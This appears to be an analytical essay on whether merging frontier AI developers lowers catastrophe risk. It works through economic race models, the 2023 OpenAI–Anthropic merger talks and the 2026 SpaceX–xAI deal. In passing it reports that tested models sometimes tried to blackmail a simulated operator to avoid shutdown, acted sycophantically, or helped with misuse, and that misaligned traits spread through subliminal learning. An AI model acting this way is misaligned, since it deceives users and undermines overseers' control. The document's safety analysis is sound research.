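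A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

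The number of teams and their enmity appear in this formula only as a product, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, but also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give away part of its profits. If teams valued the causes that received the money as highly as their own success, a pledge of half the prize would halve their effective enmity. Giving a stake in the winner to a developer that stands down should work similarly.

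The results change if every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team then wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the next team divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and an enmity of 1. The lead is 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If the two strongest teams merge and their capability stays at 0.9, the lead becomes 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If the two weaker teams merge instead and reach 0.85, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 95%. Both mergers leave two teams, so the difference in risk comes from the size of the lead. By this standard, OpenAI's promise is the safer kind of arrangement because it sends help to the leader. A merger of two followers who hope to catch up could be worse than no merger.

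Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a real AI race may have no finish line, with companies competing indefinitely to stay ahead. But they also note that a front-runner in such a race has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is larger, so the point about who merges with whom probably still holds.

The risk tends to rise when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. With three teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a 33% risk if no team knows any team's capability, 50% if each team knows only its own and 53% if every team knows everyone's. This is a problem for a merge-and-assist clause with a trigger that outsiders can check, because somebody has to compare the rivals' progress, which could reveal their capabilities. Evaluators could limit the added risk by announcing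 only whether a developer has met the trigger.

Adding teams reduces the risk in one case. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and with many teams the winner is seldom weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At μ = 1, it is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the risk is already about 5% or lower, so the exception is a weak argument against merging.

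### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A merger also combines two companies' money, chips and staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Merging firms without changing the pool has the opposite effect.

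Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if there are fewer firms than this, but if there are more, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the one that succeeds. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

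A hypothetical example shows how it can be rational for a firm to race to build AGI that it would not build alone. Suppose whichever firm reaches AGI has a 20% chance of causing doom, a safe win is worth 10 to the winner, and doom is worth −60 to every firm. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 on average, so a firm alone in the market would not build AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −12, while racing gives it some chance of getting −4 instead.

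This might explain why company leaders warn the public about catastrophe while spending billions to develop AI faster. But a leader who thinks rivals are more careless would do the same even in a market below the critical size.

The critical size also determines whether giving firms more resources helps. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a crowded market they also make doom more likely, but with fewer firms they can make it less likely, because each firm has enough to do safety work alongside its other research. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A merge-and-assist promise does both at once. If OpenAI left the race and gave its chips to the leader while several other developers were still competing, having one fewer competitor would tend to lower the risk, but the extra chips might raise it.

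Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached a rather different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but if the loosest developer passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one loses strength without making anybody safer, so all of them end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the developer most eager to win.

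In this model, a single developer takes no risk because it has nobody to beat. Two developers are the worst case, at least if the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. With more rivals, a slight gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins, while the loss from a catastrophe stays the same. If the prize is worth a tenth of that loss and strength counts heavily in the contest (a value of 30 for the exponent Polborn uses), the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two developers, 39% with three and 32% with five. Merging from three developers to two therefore increases the danger slightly, while merging from two to one eliminates it.

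The two models give different results for mergers that leave several developers because they treat speed differently. In the 2026 model, speed uses up resources that could have gone to safety. In Polborn's, a developer can loosen its restrictions without using any of those resources. Real developers face both pressures, since they can move chips from safety testing to training or skip a test altogether. Polborn's result also depends on the merged developer's priorities. If the most eager developer buys a more careful one and keeps its own priorities, the industry stays about as reckless as it was.

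### When a developer will accept a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the developers would slow. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its own computing power for safety research, chooses a share for research that makes its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest. At a research share of 50%, the period lasts 18 months.

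The danger is a catastrophic failure or loss of control, which Gan interprets as the result of misalignment. A hazard is the monthly rate of such events, and the cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of these rates over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%, and 1.39 means about 75%.

Delay raises this hazard by exposing the world to each generation of models for longer, and lowers it by giving researchers more time to work on safety before the next generation arrives. With the numbers Gan chose, delay lowers the hazard on balance. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, delay would raise the hazard, and the developers would not slow down even if they could all agree to.

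Five quantities determine what a developer wants:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction by which a payoff loses value if it comes a month later. It is 0.25%.
- Π is the prize for commercial leadership, which one developer wins.
- *B* is the value of the business that each developer keeps even without the prize. The prize is three times as large, so Π = 3*B*.
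- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by e^κ. With κ = 0.075, a lead of a year multiplies them by 2.5.

A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake. Suppose *N* developers are equally far along, so each has a 1/*N* chance of the prize, and one considers finishing a month later than planned.

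1. *It has to wait.* Its whole stake arrives a month later, which costs it a fraction *r* of that stake.
2. *It falls behind.* Its chance of the prize drops by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*), and it loses that much of Π. Its expected stake is Π/*N* + *B*, so as a fraction of its stake it loses κ(*N* − 1)Π / [*N*(Π + *NB*)].
3. *It makes a catastrophe less likely.* Let *V* be the fall in cumulative hazard if every developer took an extra month. Each developer accounts for 1/*N* of the danger, so by delaying alone it lowers the hazard by *V*/*N*.

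The developer accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)Π / [*N*(Π + *NB*)].

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

The right side is how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. The table gives this threshold for one to four developers, in percent per month, where 1% means a fall of 0.01 in cumulative hazard.

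| Developers | Waiting and shared danger, *Nr* | Contest for the prize | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

Under a common rule, which limits every developer to the same speed of development, the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25%. All the developers slow together, so no developer's chance of winning the prize changes, and the whole fall in hazard counts in setting the limit. The hurdle is the same when there is only one developer.

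To see what 8.3% means, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75% and an extra month for all three developers would cut it to 74%. All three would refuse the extra month, because none would accept its part of the delay unless the chance fell to about 73%. In a model by other economists, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players also race, however large the catastrophe is, because it would hit them whoever caused it.

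Gan assumes that three racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, then finds the κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to devote that share to research. Because κ was not measured, the model cannot show that developers are racing.

### What happens with fewer developers

The table below shows the outcomes. The coordinated pace is the one a common rule would set, and it is so slow that research uses well under 1% of computing power.

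| Situation | Research share | Months to the end of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One of three slows to the coordinated pace but stays | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | 69 and about 20 | 57% |
| Two race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

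In this model, most of the benefit of consolidation comes from the last two mergers. A merger from five developers to four does not change the risk, because they race as fast as they can in either case. Going from four to three lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, and going from three to two lowers it by 22. Going from two to one should bring the risk down to 6%, since the hurdle is then the same as under a common rule.

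If one of the three developers slows almost to a standstill without merging, the risk drops by 18 percentage points, which is not much less than a merger achieves. The developer would give up nearly all hope of the prize, but it would keep its own staff and models and could go on checking the others. This is an argument for the weaker reading of OpenAI's promise, in which a company stops competing but does not hand everything over. Slowing one developer is still a poor substitute for a common rule, since it achieves only 27% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Milder restraint does less, and if one developer cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls only to 68%.

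When one developer slows slightly, its rivals may even speed up. With *N* equal developers, the others slow too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. Gan sets Π/*B* at 3, so the other developer slows if there are two developers (a threshold of 0), rivals do not react to a small change if there are three (a threshold of 3), and they speed up if there are four (a threshold of 8). UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from its own economists, that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan's condition suggests that this is more likely with fewer developers, which is another advantage of consolidation if any remaining developer is inclined to be careful.

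Other changes could reduce the risk more than a merger from three developers to two. If the prize no longer depended on speed, three separate developers would put 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each took the full danger of its own research into account, they would choose 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. Profit-sharing could weaken the competition, and liability for harm could make developers account for the danger they impose on others. Neither would work as completely as these figures assume, but both leave the number of developers unchanged.

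Racing also cancels part of the benefit of sharing better safety methods. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But three racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. For a related reason, Gan predicts that the White House Accord will not slow the race. Six companies agreed to safety audits under the accord, but it sets no limit on speed.

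### The same model with less danger

The 75% risk for three developers is an assumption taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also refits the three-developer model to a risk of 25%, the probability that another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The hurdle for a racing developer falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the main case.

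Gan does not report the result for two developers at this level. The fitted hurdle implies a κ of just under 0.01. Putting that into the condition gives a hurdle of about 1.1% for two developers. A merger would therefore still slow the survivors, but there would be less risk to remove.

The contest also matters less when the danger is smaller. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%. At 10%, an extra month is worth 0.63% to three developers who put half their computing power into research, less than the 0.75% they would demand even if speed won them nothing. They would go at least that fast because they are impatient and each ignores most of the danger it creates, so the number of rivals competing for the prize would not be the main problem.

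### Counting the danger differently

The main results also depend on how the model divides the hazard among developers. Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given pace constant regardless of the number of developers, so each accounts for a third of it when there are three and half when there are two. A merger therefore makes each remaining developer bear more of the hazard it creates, which causes much of the slowdown.

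The paper also considers the case in which each developer brings a fixed amount of danger with it. If that amount is a third of the original industry's, the hurdle becomes

3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *NB*).

This gives 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The hurdle peaks at three because each extra developer lowers everyone's chance of winning the prize, so the prize becomes a smaller part of what each has at stake relative to the business it would keep anyway. More developers therefore don't necessarily make each one research faster, and a merger that reduced four developers to three would make the remaining ones race slightly harder.

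Total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan computed, up to five. For a merger from three to two, Gan's figures imply that the survivors would cut research only to about 35%, and that total risk would be about 56%. That is close to the 53% in the main case, where the survivors slow down a great deal, but here most of the benefit comes from having one fewer source of danger. That benefit depends on the merged company closing one of its two frontier projects. If it kept both going at the old pace, the merger would reduce the risk much less.

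### Publishing every finding

The race would also disappear in this model if every developer published each capability finding immediately. All the developers would then work from the same frontier and arrive at the same time, so going faster would not improve anyone's chance of winning the prize.

Publication would also make each developer face all the danger it creates. With separate projects, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but considers only 1/*N* of the danger. With a shared frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the common danger, each by 1/*N* as much as a general speed-up would. The two fractions cancel, so the developer accepts a month's delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, as under a common rule. Even without a merger, the average research share falls to 0.06% and the risk to 6%.

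This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that open information usually makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't use their rivals' work, so a team that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to cut corners. In Gan's case the competitor receives the work itself, which leaves no lead to defend.

Real publication would fall well short of this. A developer that published its findings three months late would keep a three-month lead, and one that kept a single important method secret would regain some of its reason to hurry. Publication would also reach foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out, and could let newcomers enter the race, although the model fixes the number of developers. An advantage over a merger is that several developers would remain and could check one another's systems, but their shared methods would make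 correlated failures more likely.

### What the models leave out

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one developer destroys everyone's stake, and no other developer's system can prevent it. This matches the earlier assumption that one misaligned system is enough for disaster, so the model cannot account for the loss of a rival whose system might have stopped a misaligned one.

The model also doesn't pool the merged developers' computing power. A merged company with two companies' chips could keep up the same pace by devoting half as large a share of them to research and use the rest for safety, or it could use all the chips to go faster. The model also has no foreign rivals, so a country's last remaining developer can safely take 69 months. With a strong competitor abroad, that developer would be one of two in the race.

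Gan also considers only the developers' own losses. The common rule in the table maximises their joint profits, so a government that cared about harm to everyone else might want an even slower pace. Gan assumes that developers earn nothing from customers during the race, although a real company might lose a lot of revenue by delaying its next model.

The other models share the most important of these assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, the disaster is equally bad for everyone, and the losing teams can do nothing about it. A merged team is no more capable on average than any other. The model does cover foreign rivals, because a team can belong to any country. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms spend resources on speed or safety but not on defending against another firm's AI. Their fixed pool of resources does allow for a merger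 that combines resources, which Gan's model does not. In Polborn's model, one developer's mistake is also a catastrophe for everyone. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a single disaster likewise ends both firms' profits.

All of these models can therefore apply to a single-system takeover in which the first misaligned system to appear meets no effective resistance. They are of little use for studying a takeover by many systems, because they include no AI systems that collude or fight, and no businesses or armies that keep automating after the developers have finished. Polborn suggests that the catastrophe could also represent AI rapidly replacing most jobs. But in the model, the least careful developer triggers the catastrophe by crossing a threshold, which is not how a gradual loss of control would happen.

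A rough calculation shows how much the missing protection from rivals could matter. If failures at different developers are independent, Gan's 75% risk with three developers implies a 37% chance of failure at each, and the 53% risk with two implies 31% at each. Suppose that any developer whose system hasn't failed can always contain the others' failures, so that a catastrophe requires all the developers to fail. The risk is then about 5% with three developers, 10% with two and 6% with one. Merging from three to two would double the risk, whereas on Gan's figures it lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. Weighing the two cases together, the merger is still worth making unless one is more than about 82% confident that rivals can contain a bad system. The calculation ignores that developers would probably race harder if they trusted their rivals to contain a failure.

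The merger from two developers to one lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, even if rivals give perfect protection. In the earlier toy calculation, by contrast, the last merger was the hardest to justify. That calculation held each system's chance of being misaligned constant, whereas Gan's lone developer takes 69 months over work that two rivals would finish in 28. At the rivals' pace, its risk would be 53%, with no rival left to contain a failure. The case for the last merger therefore depends on whether a company with no competitors would wait more than three extra years, against the wishes of investors who expect a return and a government that may be watching foreign laboratories.

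## The proposed merger of OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2023

Two leading AI developers have discussed a merger at least once. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Over the next two days, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about combining the companies. The companies did not merge, and Altman returned as chief executive the following week. Much of the detail emerged later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist and a director in 2023, gave a deposition in that case on 1 October 2025.

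### Who proposed what

The four directors who dismissed Altman were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said all four had concluded they could not believe what he told them. She said the situation became critical after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020 over differences about how to run an AI company when the technology was advancing so fast, according to The Information. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2023), the researchers who went on to form Anthropic had first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out. The board refused then, but by November 2023 it had come to agree with them.

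Press reports at the time said OpenAI approached Anthropic. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter, who said the board had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and potentially merging the companies. He declined both. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, described the merger as part of an effort to persuade him to take the job. On this account, the board mainly wanted a new chief executive.

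Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, probably on the Saturday, but that he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, Toner denied arranging the directors' call with Anthropic, and it remains unclear who did.

There is less doubt about who would have been in charge. According to both the press reports and the testimony, Amodei would have run OpenAI, so the leadership would have come from Anthropic, the smaller company.

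The directors disagree about who favoured the idea. Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about it, that the others were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner disputes that any of them supported a merger. In testimony that jurors heard in May 2026 (Field and Lopatto, 2026), she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The two accounts are not far apart, since Sutskever strongly opposed the merger and may have taken his colleagues' willingness to discuss it for support. The alternatives were also getting worse. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of a report on the former directors' testimony, mentions that OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign and that Mira Murati, the head of technology, had become unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive.

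Sutskever's evidence is better on how the talks ended, because he was on the call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He recalled that Anthropic was excited about the proposal but raised practical obstacles, and that the discussions were extremely brief. This fits the report that Dario Amodei declined. Sutskever could not say what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute suggests that they involved the companies' agreements with investors, which is plausible because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google, two of its main competitors, had recently agreed to invest in Anthropic.

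None of these accounts describes the board invoking OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. The board was trying to survive a management crisis, and nobody thought Anthropic was about to build AGI. But the episode tested whether OpenAI's people would accept the kind of sacrifice the charter describes. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. Most of the staff disagreed, and by Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft.

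### What the merger would have joined

On paper, the merged company would have combined five things:

- *Model weights.* It would have owned both GPT-4 and Claude 2, then the two companies' main models. It could have used each to check the other, but developing two sets of models for the same customers is expensive, so it would probably have dropped one.
- *Computing power.* OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. Those suppliers might not have let a company run by their competitor's partner use the chips as it liked.
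- *Staff.* Many of Anthropic's researchers had worked at OpenAI before, which would have made it easier to combine the teams, though some had left because they disliked how OpenAI was run.
- *Safety policy.* Anthropic had published a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI published its own that December. OpenAI's 2025 version lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With a single policy, neither half of the merged company could have used the other as a reason to relax. But any mistake in that policy would have applied to both.
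- *Command.* One chief executive and one board would have decided what to train and when to release it.

The least certain part of the merger was whether OpenAI's staff would stay. Field and Lopatto reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he wanted Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to join Microsoft instead of starting a new competitor. Microsoft already had the computing power and sold products built on OpenAI's models. If most of OpenAI's researchers had followed Altman to Microsoft, Amodei would have been running a merged company with OpenAI's name but few of its people. Microsoft would have had a new frontier laboratory, so the merger might not have reduced the number of frontier developers.

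### What it would have removed

A merger would also have eliminated Anthropic as a separate employer. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, publicly rebuked the company, and joined Anthropic the same month. Without Anthropic, he could have gone to Google or a university, but he would have had fewer places to continue the same work with frontier models. Being able to leave also gives employees some influence while they stay, since a developer that ignores its safety researchers may lose them to a competitor.

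This benefit has a drawback. Anthropic began when dissenting staff left OpenAI, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split led to a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. A merger might not have prevented more splits. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

The merger would also have reduced outside checking of AI systems. A second developer has its own models, and its researchers can test a rival's system with skills and equipment that few other outsiders have. Independent evaluators and government institutes also test frontier models, but they do not train models that strong themselves.

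### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each gave the other access to models it had already released, with some external safeguards relaxed, and ran its own safety tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

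Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including simulated requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users when it should not have. When researchers gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive, all the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

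OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to persuade them to ignore their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

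Some of these faults appeared mainly in one company's models, and others appeared in both. A rival's model is most useful as a monitor for the first kind, such as GPT-4o's readiness to help with misuse. It is less useful for blackmail, because a Claude model watching an OpenAI model might have the same tendency. But Anthropic's researchers still discovered the blackmail in both companies' models, so a second team of people can be a useful check even on faults the models share.

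The exercise covered only models that the public was already using, so it could not have stopped a dangerous release. Each company had also developed its tests largely on its own models, which makes the comparison between them less fair. Relations between the companies were also poor. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

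In 2026 the companies discussed testing each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they came close to an agreement, and Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal reached the contracts stage before it collapsed. The companies had carried out a voluntary exercise a year earlier, so Ehsan goes too far in calling this a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. But the failed deal means that a merger now would remove a check the two companies have used only occasionally. A merged company could even make such testing routine by keeping two separate teams, though both would answer to the same chief executive.

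### Whether different developers' models make the same mistakes

A second set of models gives less protection the more often it fails in the same places as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. A rate of 60% would result if a shared cause led the models to the same wrong answer in 40% of their joint errors and they guessed at random in the rest.

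Some of that agreement is to be expected, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people choose it too. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, which supports the idea that a second developer's model adds something as a check. But the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they had different developers and designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. So a second developer's model may become a weaker check as both developers' models improve.

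Another experiment gives a reason to keep the two companies' models separate. In *Subliminal Learning*, also from 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to prefer owls, even though the lists never mentioned them. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. If a merged company trained all its models from one base, a hidden fault could therefore spread among them, which is much less likely between the models of two separate companies.

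A rough calculation shows how much a rival's checks help when they are only partly independent of a developer's own. Suppose each company's checks miss a dangerous fault 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If shared blind spots make them succeed or fail together half the time, and they are otherwise independent, both miss it 19.5% of the time. The rival would still catch about a third of the faults that the developer missed.

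Nobody has measured how often frontier models share the faults that would matter in a takeover, and errors on exam questions are only a weak proxy. Still, the evidence is enough to reject the assumption that the models' failures are entirely independent. The first toy calculation compared independent failures with half-shared ones, and the half-shared columns are probably closer to the truth.

### The same merger in late 2026

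In November 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead. Google had not yet released Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and was probably about as far behind as Anthropic. Absorbing Anthropic would have given OpenAI more researchers and chips, but Google would still have been about as far behind. The merger might have had a larger effect over the next three years, because without their rivalry OpenAI and Anthropic might both have released models more slowly, unless Altman's new laboratory at Microsoft had taken Anthropic's place in the race.

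By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field together, so a merger would remove each company's closest competitor. If the next developer were four months behind, the merged company's lead would grow from almost nothing to four months, which it could use for safety work. But Google, SpaceX, Meta and several Chinese developers would remain, and the economic models mostly predict that removing one competitor among so many does little to slow the others.

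Losing a rival developer as a check would also matter more now than in 2023. No AI system could have taken control then, so a rival's system would have had little to stop. People would have had years to notice that the merger was a mistake, and dissenting staff would have had time to start another company. Current models can break into real computer systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If the two companies merged now, the remaining developers might be close enough in capability to keep the merged company racing but too weak to contain one of its systems if it went wrong.

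A merger would also be much harder to arrange now. In 2023, a few directors could try to arrange one over a weekend. Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq, as Fortune reported in November 2026, so its shareholders would normally have to approve a takeover. Competition authorities would almost certainly investigate a merger of the two leading AI companies.

### Whether it matters who takes over whom

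In Sutskever's account, Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. If OpenAI had instead taken over Anthropic, the number of developers, the chips and the models would have been the same, but different people would have chosen the safety policy and decided when to release a model. That difference should matter to anyone who trusts one group more than the other.

The effect can be as large as the effect of the merger itself. Suppose there are three developers, and the chance of building a misaligned system is 5% for a careful one, 15% for a careless one and 10% for the third. Assume that the failures are independent and that the company that takes over applies its own standards to everything.

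| Situation | Risk if one misaligned system is enough | Risk if all must be misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate developers | 27.3% | 0.075% |
| The careful one takes over the careless one | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| The careless one takes over the careful one | 23.5% | 1.5% |

If one misaligned system is enough for disaster, the risk differs by 9 percentage points depending on which developer survives the merger. Removing a developer while keeping the average level of care would change the risk by about 8 points. If disaster requires all the systems to be misaligned, the merger raises the risk whichever developer survives, but the risk is three times as high with the less careful survivor as with the more careful one.

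The same reasoning could lead someone to oppose a takeover of Anthropic by OpenAI but welcome a takeover of both by Google. Google has other profitable businesses, so it may feel less need to hurry, and it has long experience of defending its systems against theft. A takeover by Google would also remove two competitors instead of one. But Google might hurry because AI threatens its search business.

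Outsiders cannot verify which developer is safer. The 2025 tests did not clearly rank the two companies, since one OpenAI model did at least as well as Anthropic's models and two other OpenAI models did worse. Judging the people who lead the developers is no easier. Sutskever had worked with Altman for years, yet much of his memo to the board about Altman's conduct relied on what Murati had told him. He later testified that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. He also expected whoever ends up in charge of AGI to be good at gaining power, which would make choosing between candidates a lot like choosing between politicians.

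Companies also change. Someone who preferred Anthropic in 2023 would have been choosing a young company with close ties to people worried about AI risk. By November 2026, Anthropic had public shareholders to satisfy, and Fortune was describing its "acrimonious breakup" with the safety movement that had helped create it.

This uncertainty weakens the argument about who takes over whom but does not refute it. If nobody can tell the careful developer from the careless one and the survivor is chosen at random, the expected risk in the first column is 19%, the same as if both had been average. Any test that does better than chance lowers that risk. The greater worry is that the choice will not be random. OpenAI's directors could offer the company to Amodei because they briefly controlled who ran it. In an ordinary acquisition, the company with more money usually survives, and it may have more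 money because it moved faster.

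## Acquisitions in practice: SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

OpenAI and Anthropic never combined, but several other AI companies have been bought. Buying a rival reduces the number of competitors. Buying a customer or supplier, which economists call a vertical merger, leaves the number of frontier developers unchanged but can make one of them stronger or change which companies depend on each other. The largest AI deals of 2026 involved SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and none of them removed a frontier developer.

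### SpaceX takes over xAI

On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would merge with xAI, the AI company he had founded to compete with OpenAI and others. xAI made the Grok models and owned the social network X. The combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) called xAI's results mixed, because antisemitic answers and sexualised images from Grok had overshadowed its technical progress. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement did not mention Grok.

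SpaceX was not a frontier developer before it merged with xAI, so the merger left the number of frontier developers unchanged. Musk already ran both companies, so he still controlled xAI's computing power. The main change was financial. According to *xAI Blasts Off*, the merger gave xAI's research access to richer financing, and SpaceX hoped to raise roughly $50 billion by listing its shares. Without that money, xAI might eventually have had to slow down or sell itself to a competitor, so the merger may have prevented consolidation.

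SpaceX announced no safety condition. In March, the US Federal Trade Commission cleared a related transaction in which Tesla exchanged its stake in xAI for SpaceX shares (Munene, *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance*), but that review did not cover the merger itself.

### Anthropic rents chips from a competitor

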